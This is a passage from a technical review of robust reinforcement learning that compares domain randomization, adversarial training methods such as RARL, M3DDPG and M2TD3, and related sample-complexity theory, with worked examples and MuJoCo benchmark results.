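where $\mathcal{U}(\Omega)$ is the uniform distribution over the box. The only change from the max-min objective is an average in place of the minimum, but this can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose one gait earns 5,000 on nine out of ten floors and 200 on the slickest, while another earns 3,000 on all ten. DR favors the uneven gait, which averages 4,520. Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, saw this pattern on a pole-balancing task, where DR's policy did well over most of the range of pole masses but poorly with the lightest poles.

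The average also depends on where each range lies relative to the default value. Walker's default friction is close to the low end of its range, so only about 15% of uniform draws give a slicker floor. The share of training data from slick floors can be even smaller, because an episode ends when Walker falls. If it falls after 50 steps on a slick floor and lasts 1,000 steps elsewhere, a slick-floor episode adds a twentieth as many transitions to the replay buffer as any other episode.

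In the DR baseline that Tanabe and colleagues built on TD3, neither the policy nor the critic receives $\omega$. The critic learns from transitions pooled across all floors, as if they came from one environment with random friction. In their comparison of value functions, DR averages over $\omega$ at every step, as if the floor changed from one step to the next, so a fall that is certain on a slick floor is treated as a small chance of falling on any floor.

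EPOpt (Rajeswaran et al., 2016) is a compromise between maximizing the average return and maximizing the minimum return. It also randomizes the parameters, but trains only on the worst fraction of the resulting runs.

### RARL and its adversary

If the worst environments occupy a small part of the set, random draws will rarely hit them. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) proposed training a second agent, the adversary, to produce hard cases. At every step of their method, RARL, the main agent (the protagonist) chooses the robot's torques, and the adversary chooses forces to apply at fixed points on the robot's body. The adversary's reward is the negative of the protagonist's. In the Walker task, the adversary pushes on both feet, and in HalfCheetah it pushes on the torso and both feet.

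The protagonist learns for a number of iterations while the adversary stays frozen, then the adversary learns while the protagonist stays frozen, and the cycle repeats. The adversary has to keep learning because a protagonist that always faced the same one could overfit to its pushes. In Hopper, the adversary learned pushes that made physical sense. It pushed horizontally against the motion while the robot was in the air, and it counteracted gravity and reduced friction while the foot was on the ground.

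The user controls robustness by setting the adversary's maximum force. If it is zero, RARL is ordinary reinforcement learning. If it is too large, learning becomes unstable, and in the extreme case the protagonist can never complete the task.

Pinto and colleagues chose forces because they considered it infeasible to list every parameter that might differ between training and testing. They argue that such differences act like extra forces. Higher friction, for instance, resembles a force at the contact point against the direction of motion. But Hopper's adversary can only push on the foot, so it probably imitates a change in friction better than it imitates a heavier torso. RARL's policies still performed better than the baseline's when Pinto and colleagues changed the torso mass and friction at test time.

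Whether the original RARL counts as full-set training depends on the uncertainty set. RARL samples from the set if it consists of forces. If the set consists of ranges of masses and frictions, RARL trains only at the default values of those parameters. Zouitine and colleagues group RARL with NR-MDP, whose adversary also adds a disturbance to the nominal dynamics.

Later comparisons often use a version of RARL in which the adversary outputs $\omega$ instead of a force. Pinto and colleagues had mentioned that an adversary in a simulator could also change the friction or mass, and Tanabe and colleagues adapted the method in this way. The benchmark suite by Zouitine and colleagues includes a wrapper for the same purpose. This version of RARL does collect data in perturbed environments, so its scores on a box of masses and frictions are evidence about full-set training.

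### Why alternating updates can fail

Tanabe and colleagues argue that RARL's alternating scheme can fail even on easy problems. Their example is the function

$$f(x,y)=y^2-x^2+\alpha xy,$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. Let the agent choose $x$ to make $f$ as large as possible and the adversary choose $y$ to make it as small as possible. The solution is $x=y=0$, where neither player can gain by moving.

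Now the players take turns, each choosing the best response to the other's last move. For a fixed $y$, the agent's best response is $x=\alpha y/2$, where the derivative $-2x+\alpha y$ is zero. For a fixed $x$, the adversary's best response is $y=-\alpha x/2$, where the derivative $2y+\alpha x$ is zero. A full round therefore multiplies $x$ by $-\alpha^2/4$. With $\alpha=3$ and starting from $x=1$, the adversary moves to $y=-1.5$, the agent to $x=-2.25$, the adversary to $y=3.375$ and the agent to $x\approx5.06$. Whenever $\alpha$ is greater than 2, the moves keep growing.

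Small simultaneous steps can avoid this. If both players move along their own gradients at the same time with step size $\lambda$, each step multiplies the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{(1-2\lambda)^2+\lambda^2\alpha^2}$. For $\alpha=3$ and $\lambda=0.1$ this factor is about 0.85, so the players spiral in to the solution. (With a step size above about 0.31 they would still diverge.)

A real uncertainty set is bounded, which keeps friction finite but doesn't make the alternating scheme converge. If $x$ and $y$ must stay between −1 and 1 and $\alpha$ is 3, the players cycle through the four corners of the square and never reach the center. The equivalent for Walker would be a policy that learns to handle slippery floors, loses that skill when the adversary switches to high-friction ones, and has to relearn it when the adversary switches back.

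RARL doesn't compute exact best responses, because each phase has a limited number of iterations. Tanabe and colleagues concede that stopping each phase early would reduce the problem, but they think RARL would remain unstable. Its critic doesn't receive the adversary's choice as input, so the returns it has to predict shift whenever the adversary changes. *UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes a protagonist that has to adapt to a new adversary before its own policy has converged. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary can also converge faster than the protagonist, which makes its disturbances too aggressive.

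Wu and colleagues average out some of the instability by training many critics in parallel, and they list other methods that strengthen the adversary gradually. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) trains the agent against several adversaries at once, so that it can't specialize in beating one.

### M3DDPG and the adversary that chooses at every step

M3DDPG does give the critic the adversary's choice, but it assumes a stronger adversary. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, designed it for games with several agents, where each one learns to do well even if all the others act against it. Tanabe and colleagues reduced the game to two players and made the opponent's action the parameter vector $\omega$. The critic then learns toward the target

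$$r_\omega(s,a)+\gamma\min_{\omega'\in\Omega}Q\big(s',\pi(s'),\omega'\big).$$

Because of the minimum, the policy trains against the dynamic adversary of the robust Bellman equation. A policy's value against this adversary is at most its return in the worst fixed environment, and can be much lower.

Suppose a robot's gait alternates between left and right steps. With a light torso, it earns a reward of 10 for each left step and 0 for each right step, and with a heavy torso it's the other way around. The gait averages 5 per step with either torso, but an adversary that can swap the torso between steps can reduce the reward for every step to 0. If the robot could also shuffle and reliably earn 3 per step, M3DDPG would favor the shuffle. In a test where the torso stays the same for the whole episode, the shuffle would earn 2 less per step than the alternating gait with either torso.

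Li and colleagues thought finding the exact minimum would take too much computation, so M3DDPG approximates it with one gradient step on the opponents' actions. The resulting adversary is weaker than one that finds the exact minimum. The step size needs tuning, because the policy can be far from the max-min solution if the step is too small, and the agents may fail to learn if it is too large. Even with this weaker adversary, Tanabe and colleagues attribute M3DDPG's low scores on their tasks to the adversary being too strong.

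### M2TD3's critic

Tanabe and colleagues designed M2TD3 for parameters that are unknown but stay fixed during an episode. One of their examples is a controller for mass-produced robot arms that differ slightly because of manufacturing errors. An arm's mass varies from one unit to the next but doesn't change during a movement.

M2TD3's critic takes $\omega$ as an input alongside the state and action, and every transition in the replay buffer includes the $\omega$ that produced it. The target is

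$$r_\omega(s,a)+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(s'),\omega\big).$$

M2TD3 uses the same $\omega$ on both sides of the update, unlike M3DDPG, so its critic estimates the return in a fixed environment. In the algorithm that Tanabe and colleagues published, $\omega$ changes only between episodes, the target has no minimum over $\omega$, and the updates are simultaneous. Zouitine and colleagues describe M2TD3 differently, as solving the dynamic problem by alternating updates.

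M2TD3 keeps TD3's two critics. It adds a little noise to $\omega$ when computing the target, which makes the critics' estimates vary more smoothly across environments. The policy never receives $\omega$, which would be unknown on a real robot.

The critic can estimate how well the current policy would do in an environment without running it there. Given $M$ states $s_1,\dots,s_M$ from the replay buffer and a candidate environment $\hat\omega$, the estimate is

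$$J(\pi,\hat\omega)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}Q\big(s_i,\pi(s_i),\hat\omega\big).$$

M2TD3 takes two gradient steps at the same time, one changing the policy to raise $J$ and the other changing $\hat\omega$ to lower it. The example with $x$ and $y$ used the same simultaneous scheme, but convergence there doesn't guarantee convergence with neural networks.

$J$ only approximates the return under $\hat\omega$, because the states come from all the environments in the buffer. The robot may rarely reach some of those states under $\hat\omega$. The approximation would disappear if all the data came from $\hat\omega$.

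### Several candidates for the worst environment

M2TD3 keeps five candidates $\hat\omega_1,\dots,\hat\omega_5$ instead of one, partly because gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum. A single candidate might settle on a heavy torso that is fairly hard for the policy, even though a light torso would be much harder. The policy would then become robust around the heavy torso and perform poorly elsewhere.

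In some cases, even a perfect search would need more than one candidate environment. Suppose a change in gait helps on slick floors but hurts on grippy ones. The best compromise may be a gait that performs equally badly on both. A single candidate would switch back and forth between the two floors, and the policy would change with it, much as in the cycle around the corners of the square.

After every second simulation step, M2TD3 does the following:

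1. It computes $J$ for each candidate on the same batch of states.
2. It changes the policy to raise $J$ for the candidate with the lowest value.
3. It moves that candidate to lower its $J$ further, and leaves the other candidates where they are.
4. It replaces any candidate that has become redundant with a uniform random draw from $\Omega$.

Two refresh rules define "redundant". Under the distance rule, M2TD3 replaces a candidate that is within 0.1 of another. Under the frequency rule, it replaces a candidate that is rarely the worst. It tracks this with a share $p_k$ for each candidate, which starts at 20%, and it replaces the candidate when the share falls to 5% or less. Otherwise, the share changes at each policy update according to

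$$p_k\leftarrow\Big(1-\frac1T\Big)p_k+\frac1T\,\mathbb{1}\{k\text{ is the worst}\},$$

where $T$ is the length of the last episode and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for the worst candidate and 0 for the others. If episodes last 1,000 steps, a candidate that is never the worst falls from 20% to 5% in about 1,390 updates. If they last 100 steps, it takes about 140. Tanabe and colleagues chose this rule because a short episode suggests that the robot has just met a bad environment. The shares then shift quickly toward the candidate near it, and the harmless candidates move on sooner.

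Tanabe and colleagues also tested a softer variant, SoftM2TD3, which trains the policy on an average over all five candidates, weighted by their shares. The shares are equal at first, so training begins much like DR. It becomes more like M2TD3 as one candidate comes to dominate. They tried this variant because DR sometimes achieved a better worst-case return than M2TD3 where performance varied little across the set. They suspect that was because the max-min problem is harder to optimize than the average.

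### Why M2TD3 also samples elsewhere

The agent also trains in environments other than the candidates. A sampler draws $\omega$ at the start of each episode. For the first 100,000 steps, it draws uniformly from $\Omega$, as DR does. Training lasts 2 to 5 million steps, so this phase is 2% to 5% of the total.

After that, the sampler picks a candidate with probability equal to its share and adds Gaussian noise to it. The spread of the noise starts at half the length of each parameter's range and shrinks to a twentieth by the middle of training. If a draw lands outside the box, the sampler moves it to the nearest edge, so extreme values come up often while the noise is wide.

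M2TD3 needs this variety because it searches for the worst environment using the critic's gradient with respect to $\omega$. If the buffer contained only nominal transitions, every transition would have the same $\omega$, and the critic could not learn from the data how the return depends on it. Its estimate for a slick floor would reflect only how the network happens to extrapolate, so the candidates would drift in an arbitrary direction.

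Data from only part of the set can also mislead the search. If the critic's estimate for some environment is too low, a candidate moves toward it, the sampler collects data nearby, and the critic corrects the estimate. An estimate that is too high can persist, because the candidates stay away from that environment and the sampler rarely collects data there. Without random exploration, a worst-case method could therefore easily miss environments that are worse than the critic predicts, even though it needs to find them.

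In *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021) trained an agent on an inverted pendulum against a greedy adversary that could set the pendulum's mass but did not explore. The adversary quickly chose a small mass and kept it for the rest of training, so the agent learned to handle only that mass and performed poorly with others.

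Too much exploration is also a problem, because if the data come evenly from the whole set, $J$ approximates the return in the worst environment less closely, and the policy that maximizes $J$ may not be the most robust. Shrinking the noise over time is a compromise between training the critic broadly and training the policy on the right states.

The worst environment changes as the policy learns, so the sampler also has to keep track of it. On HalfCheetah with uncertain friction, Tanabe and colleagues found that the friction with the lowest return alternated between 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0. The candidates that M2TD3 trained against were near 0.1 and 4.0 early on and near 0.5 in the middle of training. HalfCheetah's nominal friction is 0.4, so the worst friction was sometimes close to nominal, and a method that trained only at the edges of the uncertainty set would have missed it.

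### Testing the candidates and refresh rules

Tanabe and colleagues tested the number of candidates and the refresh rules on InvertedPendulum 1, in which a cart balances a pole with a mass between 1 and 31. The table gives the mean return over ten training runs, with standard errors. A perfect return is 1,000.

| Version of M2TD3 | Worst-case return | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Five candidates, both refresh rules | 822 ± 113 | 966 ± 25 |
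| One candidate | 577 ± 129 | 810 ± 90 |
| Ten candidates | 907 ± 89 | 989 ± 11 |
| Five candidates, no distance rule | 907 ± 88 | 908 ± 88 |
| Five candidates, no frequency rule | 541 ± 145 | 690 ± 125 |

Without the frequency rule, five candidates did no better than one, plausibly because the extra candidates were in harmless parts of the range and never affected the policy. The distance rule made no clear difference here, though Tanabe and colleagues suggest it could be useful with a distance measure suited to the task.

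The results are noisy. The gap between five candidates and one is 245, about 1.4 times its standard error, and the gap between ten and one is 330, about 2.1 times its standard error. Most runs also seem to have either succeeded or failed outright. With ten candidates, the mean of 907 and standard error of 89 are about what nine perfect runs and one near-total failure would produce. With five, 822 ± 113 fits eight perfect runs and two failures. If so, the apparent advantage of ten candidates over five is due to a single run.

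These experiments cover only one task with one uncertain parameter, and all versions used simultaneous updates and the exploring sampler. Tanabe and colleagues also built a version of M2TD3 on DDPG, the predecessor of TD3, which beat their DDPG version of RARL on most tasks. They attribute this to the optimization strategy. But RARL also lacks M2TD3's extra critic input and multiple candidates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gain from replacing alternating updates with simultaneous ones.

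## Why would data from perturbed environments help?

An agent that trains only on the default floor can learn about slick floors only from the slips that happen there. If it rarely or never slips, a pessimistic learning rule has little or no data about slipping to learn from. This is the main argument for collecting data in perturbed environments, though for some uncertainty sets nominal samples are provably enough.

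### Reweighting cannot create new outcomes

The uncertainty set behind the expectile limits how far the adversary can raise or lower the probability of each next state. With $q$ for the nominal distribution, $p$ for the adversary's and $c$ for the largest allowed ratio,

$$p(s')\le c\,q(s')\quad\text{for every } s'.$$

If $q(s')=0$, then $p(s')=0$ too, however large $c$ is. Suppose a state and action have only one possible next state, $s_1$. Then $q$ is zero everywhere else, so $p$ is too, and $p(s_1)=1$. The set contains only the nominal distribution, so the worst case equals the ordinary value.

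The same holds for balls based on relative entropy or the chi-squared divergence. If a state $s'$ has positive probability under $p$ but zero probability under $q$, the relative entropy is infinite, so $p$ is outside the ball. The chi-squared divergence is also infinite in this case, because it divides each squared difference in probability by $q(s')$.

If all possible next states have the same value, reweighting them doesn't change the expected value. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows, as a step in one of its proofs, that the nominal distribution is then already a worst case. If the values differ slightly, reweighting has little effect, because it can't push the average below the value of the worst possible next state. If next states are worth between 99 and 100, pessimism can lower the expected next value by at most 1 at that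 step.

Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, can behave differently. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, point out that this distance stays finite when $p$ includes states that $q$ rules out, although much of the earlier theory used a narrower definition that excludes such states. If the only nominal next state is worth $v$, a ball of radius $\sigma$ lets the adversary move probability $\sigma$ to the worst state anywhere. This gives $(1-\sigma)v+\sigma\min V$, which is 8 when $v=10$, the worst state is worth 0 and $\sigma=0.2$. But the agent then needs to know the value of the worst state, which it may never have visited.

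### Pessimism in a deterministic simulator

MuJoCo steps are generally deterministic, so the same physical state and torques produce the same next state. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the Gymnasium library of MuJoCo tasks, says that reproducing an experiment exactly requires the random seed and the same simulator version. Wang and colleagues had to add noise themselves to get a random nominal environment for EWoK.

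Exact expectile or relative-entropy pessimism would therefore change nothing in an unmodified MuJoCo task. This is an inference from the definitions, and the experiments support it only indirectly. If it is right, any benefit a method like ExpectRL gets from nominal MuJoCo data must have another source. One candidate is noise in the critic's targets, since TD3 normally perturbs the next action slightly when it computes them. The targets for a stored transition also shift during training as the policy changes. A neural network also can't fit every state separately, so its errors make the targets look scattered even when each transition has a single outcome.

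Results from Clavier and colleagues, who trained and tested only in the nominal environment, fit this explanation. ExpectRL with $\alpha=0.5$ is TD3 with one critic, so the first two columns below differ only in the critic's loss.

| Task | TD3 with one critic | ExpectRL, best $\alpha$ | AutoExpectRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,900 | 4,460 | 4,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,360 | 10,420 | 10,400 |
| Hopper | 2,022 | 3,100 | 3,030 |
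| Walker | 2,350 | 3,220 | 3,020 |
| HumanoidStandup | 108,700 | 119,700 | 114,300 |

On Ant, pessimism more than doubled the nominal return. It could not have done so with an exact critic, because the ordinary objective already maximizes that return. Clavier and colleagues attribute such gains to reduced overestimation. The policy learns to choose actions that the critic overrates, and a low expectile lowers those estimates. Some of ExpectRL's lead over TD3 in perturbed environments may therefore come from a more accurate critic.

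Their MuJoCo tests vary the physical parameters, which stay fixed during nominal training. They do describe Atari games as "very deterministic" when explaining why they chose MuJoCo, which might suggest they consider MuJoCo more random.

Pessimism about approximation error could still help with slick floors. Near the edge of a fall, a small change in posture causes a large drop in value, so the targets of neighboring transitions differ widely. A low expectile reduces the estimated value of such postures, and the policy may learn to avoid them.

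Varying the floor's friction produces different real outcomes for a pessimistic critic to reweight. Suppose the same posture and torque lead to a next state worth 10 on nine floors out of ten, and to a fall worth 0 on the slickest. Each floor is deterministic, but for a critic that doesn't receive the friction as an input, the combined data are equivalent to a 10% chance of falling. Its 0.2-expectile is 6.92, compared with an average of 9. If the critic did receive the friction, there would be only one outcome per floor, and the expectile would again have no effect.

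### States that the nominal environment rarely reaches

The robot also reaches different states under perturbed physics. On a slick floor, Walker's foot slides as it pushes off, and its torso may tip into postures that never occur on the default floor. A policy trained only on the default floor will still output some torque in those postures, but it has had no training data on whether that torque helps.

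He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, call this problem the information deficit. They measure it with the supremal visitation ratio,

$$C_{vr}=\sup_{\pi,h,s}\frac{q_h^{\pi}(s)}{d_h^{\pi}(s)},$$

where $d_h^\pi(s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $h$ in the nominal environment, and $q_h^\pi(s)$ is the same probability under that policy's worst kernel. If the two kernels are the same, the ratio is 1. A ratio of 10,000 means that some state is 10,000 times more common in the worst case than in training.

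He et al. study problems with finitely many states in which the agent can only run episodes in the nominal environment. They prove that for total-variation, relative-entropy and chi-squared balls, any learner's cumulative regret over $K$ episodes of the hardest problems is at least of order $\sqrt{C_{vr}K}$. Regret is the total shortfall in worst-case return compared with the best robust policy. Their algorithm, ORBIT, matches this dependence on $C_{vr}$ and $K$, and the number of episodes it needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $C_{vr}$.

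The ratio can become enormous even if the adversary has limited power at each step. Suppose Walker reaches an awkward posture only after ten slips in a row, and each slip has probability 1/4 on the default floor, so it reaches the posture about once in a million attempts. Either a chi-squared ball of radius 3 or a relative-entropy ball of radius $\log 4\approx1.39$ lets the adversary make each slip certain, so a posture that the agent almost never saw in training occurs on every attempt. The set corresponding to a 0.2-expectile is milder, but it still lets the adversary raise each slip's probability to 4/7 and the posture's to about 1 in 270.

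By contrast, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) write in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* that rarely visited states cause this trouble for total-variation balls but not for chi-squared or relative-entropy balls. For chi-squared balls, they give a sample bound that grows only polynomially with the length of the episode. The chain of slips seems to contradict this, since a learner cannot know which action works in a posture it has never seen, and the number of episodes needed to see it grows exponentially with the length of the chain. Both could be true if the bound applies only at extremely fine accuracy. For relative-entropy balls, the bound by Ghosh and colleagues contains the factor $e^{2H^2}$, where $H$ is the number of steps. With ten steps that factor is $e^{200}$, large enough to be consistent with the difficulty that He and colleagues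 describe.

Training on slick floors puts the agent in these postures. Starting nominal episodes in unusual postures would also let it practice recovering, but only with default friction, and the torque that keeps it upright there might not work when the foot keeps sliding.

### Data and objective in a three-gait example

Training across the uncertainty set usually changes both the data the agent sees and the quantity it maximizes. We can separate these changes using an example with invented returns. Suppose Walker can choose among three gaits on floors with low, nominal or high friction.

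| Gait | Low friction | Nominal friction | High friction | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 10 | 9 | 6.33 | 0 |
| Medium | 3 | 8 | 9 | 6.67 | 3 |
| Cautious | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.67 | 5 |

Nominal training picks the fast gait, whose worst-case return is 0. Domain randomization picks the medium gait because it has the highest average return, which raises the worst-case return to 3 without a pessimistic objective. The max-min objective uses the same data as domain randomization but picks the cautious gait, which raises the worst-case return to 5.

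How much of the improvement comes from data depends on how often the agent trains on each floor. Suppose low friction makes up only 15% of the draws, as slicker floors do for Walker, and the other two floors share the rest equally. The fast gait then averages 8.1 and the medium gait 7.7, so domain randomization picks the fast gait, as nominal training does, and its worst-case return is 0 despite the broader data. A max-min learner still picks the cautious gait if it finds the low-friction floor.

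In the nominal data, the fast gait has a return of 10, the middle gait 8 and the cautious gait 6. A pessimistic learner with only these data would choose the cautious gait only if it penalized the fast gait by over 4 points more than the cautious one. It might do so if the robot sometimes nearly falls when using the fast gait on the default floor. If the fast gait works cleanly there, the nominal data give no reason to prefer either of the others.

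M2TD3 differs from ExpectRL in both its data and its objective, so its lead over ExpectRL can't show how much the sampling contributed.

### When nominal samples are enough

If the uncertainty set is a ball of known radius, an agent that knows the nominal kernel for every state and action can compute the worst case.

The strongest results of this kind assume a generative model. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) defines this as a model that accepts any state-action pair and returns an independent sample of the next state. In ordinary training, the agent has to reach a state before it can learn what happens there. A physics simulator can serve as a generative model if the user can place the robot in any state. *Restoring the MuJoCo State*, a short programming guide by ubi-coro, shows how to save a simulator state and return to it later.

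In *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) worked out how many nominal samples are needed to learn a robust policy. Their algorithm draws the same number of next states for every state-action pair, estimates the nominal kernel from the observed frequencies, and repeatedly applies the robust Bellman equation to the estimate. Below, $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $\sigma$ the radius of the ball, and $\varepsilon$ the allowed shortfall from the best worst-case return. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors.

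| Problem | Sufficient number of samples | Relative to ordinary learning at $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$ | 1 |
| Total-variation ball | $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}\varepsilon^2}$ | 1/20 for $\sigma=0.2$ |
| Chi-squared ball | $\frac{SA(1+\sigma)}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$ | 200 for $\sigma=1$ |

Shi and colleagues prove that, for total variation, no algorithm can do substantially better over almost the whole range of radii. So learning a robust policy never takes more samples than learning an ordinary one, apart from those omitted factors, and it takes far fewer when the radius is large.

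At every step, the adversary can send the agent from any state to the worst one with probability $\sigma$, so starting in a good state is worth at most $1/\sigma$ more than starting in the worst one. With $\sigma=0.2$, the gap is at most 5, compared with as much as 100 without an adversary at $\gamma=0.99$. Because the values lie closer together, their averages take fewer samples to estimate.

Chi-squared balls can be much harder. When the radius $\sigma$ is around 1, the upper and lower bounds agree, and the robust problem needs on the order of $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as many samples as the ordinary one. For very large radii, the requirement grows in proportion to $\sigma$. Between these cases, the bounds differ by at most a power of $1/(1-\gamma)$. For relative-entropy balls, *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) derives tighter upper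 and lower bounds and stresses that the problem differs fundamentally from one kind of uncertainty set to another.

These theorems refute any general claim that robust learning needs perturbed data. But they assume finitely many states, so they don't apply to the MuJoCo boxes, and removing that assumption would leave a deeper problem. If the default floor sends Walker to one next state and a slick floor sends it to another, even one a millimeter away, the total-variation distance between the two outcomes is 1, the maximum. Only a ball of radius 1 contains the slick floor, and that ball contains every other kernel too. Lu and colleagues observe that the problem needs no samples at this radius, since every transition is allowed whatever the nominal kernel is.

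A distance that accounts for how far apart the next states are, such as the Wasserstein distance, could treat a millimeter's difference as small. Clavier and colleagues mention a method by Abdullah and colleagues (2019) that uses the Wasserstein distance, but note that it needs access to the model's parameters. Anyone with enough access to change the simulator's friction could also collect data on the slick floor.

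### Support shift without a generative model

Lu and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when the agent can only run episodes in the nominal environment. The example has a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0, and each episode visits three states, starting from the good one. In the nominal environment, the good state always leads back to itself. From the bad state, one action returns the agent to the good state with high probability and the other with lower probability. The problem has two versions, which differ only in which action is better.

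The uncertainty set is a total-variation ball, so the adversary can send the agent from the good state to the bad one. Suppose the radius is 0.2 and the two return probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3. Every policy earns 3 in the nominal environment. In the worst case, a policy that takes the better action in the bad state earns 2.58, and one that takes the other action earns 2.46. An agent that trains in the nominal environment never enters the bad state, so it has to guess which action is better there. However long it trains, its expected shortfall is at least 0.06 per episode in at least one of the two versions.

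A generative model makes the same problem easy, because the agent can query the bad state directly. Lu and colleagues call the difficulty the curse of support shift, because the worst kernel leads to states that have zero probability under the nominal kernel. Giving the bad state a tiny nominal probability, such as $2^{-H}$, barely helps, since the agent would still need exponentially many episodes to learn about it.

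They remove the difficulty by assuming that the lowest optimal robust value of any state is zero. A simple case is a fail state, which gives no reward and which the agent can never leave. The adversary then does the most harm by sending the agent to such a state, where its actions make no difference and there is nothing to learn.

Under this assumption, the worst-case value over a total-variation ball of radius $\rho$ equals $1-\rho$ times the worst-case value over distributions that raise no nominal probability by more than a factor of $1/(1-\rho)$. Suppose the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, and let $\rho=0.2$. The worst case in the total-variation ball moves 0.2 of probability to the bad outcome, which gives a value of 7. With the ratio limit of 1.25, the bad outcome's probability can rise only to 0.125, which gives 8.75, and multiplying by 0.8 also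 gives 7. Distributions within the ratio limit put no probability on next states that have zero probability in the nominal environment, so nominal data cover their support.

With this assumption, the algorithm by Lu and colleagues learns a near-optimal robust policy from a number of nominal episodes on the order of

$$\min\{H,1/\rho\}\,\frac{H^2SA}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

They also extend the result to sets defined by a ratio limit alone, but only if the discount factor $\gamma$ is at most the inverse of that limit. The set corresponding to a 0.2-expectile allows ratios of up to 4, so $\gamma$ could be at most 0.25, far below the usual 0.99 in MuJoCo experiments.

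Walker nearly has a fail state, because a fall ends the episode and all further reward. HalfCheetah does not, because its episodes continue even if the robot lands on its back. But even for Walker, the fail-state assumption addresses an adversary whose best move is to cause a fall that no action can undo. A slick floor also causes slips that a good policy could recover from, and a policy trained only on the default floor may have had little or no practice with them.

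## How large is the gain on the robust MuJoCo tasks?

Tanabe and colleagues compared M2TD3, domain randomization (DR) and several other full-set methods on 17 MuJoCo tasks. M2TD3 had a higher worst-case return than TD3 trained only on the nominal environment on 16 of them, while DR beat TD3 on 14 and tied on one. The gain ranges from almost nothing on HumanoidStandup to more than tenfold on the hardest Walker task. Later papers show that it depends heavily on the implementation.

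### The test protocol

The 17 tasks use six simulated robots. Five have versions with one, two and three uncertain parameters, and InvertedPendulum has versions with one and two. The number in a task's name is the number of uncertain parameters. Walker 1 varies only the floor friction, Walker 2 adds the torso mass, and Walker 3 adds the thigh mass (from 0.1 to 6.0, with a nominal value of 3.93). Two additional tasks use smaller uncertainty sets.

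Each method trains ten times with different random seeds, for 2, 4 or 5 million steps depending on the number of uncertain parameters. The test grid has ten values per parameter, so it covers 10, 100 or 1,000 environments. Each policy runs 30 times in each environment, which makes 300,000 test episodes per method on a three-parameter task. The published score is the mean worst-case return over the ten training runs.

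A policy trained only on the nominal environment is tested mostly on grid points far from it. Ant 3 varies the masses of the torso and the two front legs. The legs have nominal masses of 0.04 and 0.06, but each can weigh up to 3.0. The lowest grid value for a leg is 0.01 and the next is about 0.34, so in 990 of the 1,000 test environments at least one front leg has more than five times its nominal mass.

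### Worst-case returns on the 17 tasks

The table gives the mean worst-case returns, converted to the same units for all methods. Only the TD3 column comes from nominal-only training.

| Task | TD3 | DR | M2TD3 | M2-DDPG | M3DDPG | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 1 | 2,220 | 3,510 | 3,840 | 1,280 | 490 | −1,240 |
| Ant 2 | 1,590 | 1,640 | 4,130 | 950 | −250 | −1,770 |
| Ant 3 | −99 | −320 | 100 | −1,130 | −1,380 | −2,380 |
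| HalfCheetah 1 | −340 | 3,190 | 3,140 | 2,240 | −130 | −550 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | −530 | 2,120 | 2,610 | 2,540 | −580 | −700 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | −610 | 1,090 | 930 | 1,200 | −660 | −810 |
| Hopper 1 | 400 | 528 | 621 | 538 | 414 | 332 |
| Hopper 2 | 210 | 468 | 533 | 430 | 258 | 334 |
| Hopper 3 | 140 | 210 | 284 | 225 | 73 | 164 |
| HumanoidStandup 1 | 85,000 | 96,800 | 93,300 | 80,900 | 80,000 | 52,900 |
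| HumanoidStandup 2 | 73,000 | 73,100 | 65,000 | 62,400 | 63,700 | 57,800 |
| HumanoidStandup 3 | 57,000 | 54,100 | 62,000 | 59,600 | 60,100 | 55,400 |
| InvertedPendulum 1 | 24 | 318 | 822 | 649 | 109 | 153 |
| InvertedPendulum 2 | 3 | 57 | 356 | 110 | 2 | 2 |
| Walker 1 | 680 | 2,190 | 2,830 | 1,190 | 890 | 90 |
| Walker 2 | 280 | 2,310 | 3,140 | 850 | 390 | 60 |
| Walker 3 | 170 | 1,320 | 1,940 | 820 | 280 | 0 |

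Nominal-only TD3 does very poorly in the worst case on the pendulum, HalfCheetah and Walker. It balances the nominal pole perfectly, for a return of 1,000, but its return is only 24 with the worst pole mass. On HalfCheetah its worst-case return is negative, which usually means the robot moves backward. DR fixes much of this even though its objective is not pessimistic. On HalfCheetah 1 it raises the worst-case return from −340 to 3,190, and M2TD3 does no better.

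On HumanoidStandup, the choice of training method hardly matters. M2TD3 is about 10% above TD3 on two of the three versions and about 10% below it on the third.

Part of M2TD3's lead on Ant probably comes from learning to walk better in general. TD3 scored about 3,020 in the nominal Ant environment, where it trained. M2TD3 scored 3,840 in its worst Ant 1 environment, and the Ant 1 set includes the nominal torso mass, so M2TD3 probably beats TD3 even in the nominal environment.

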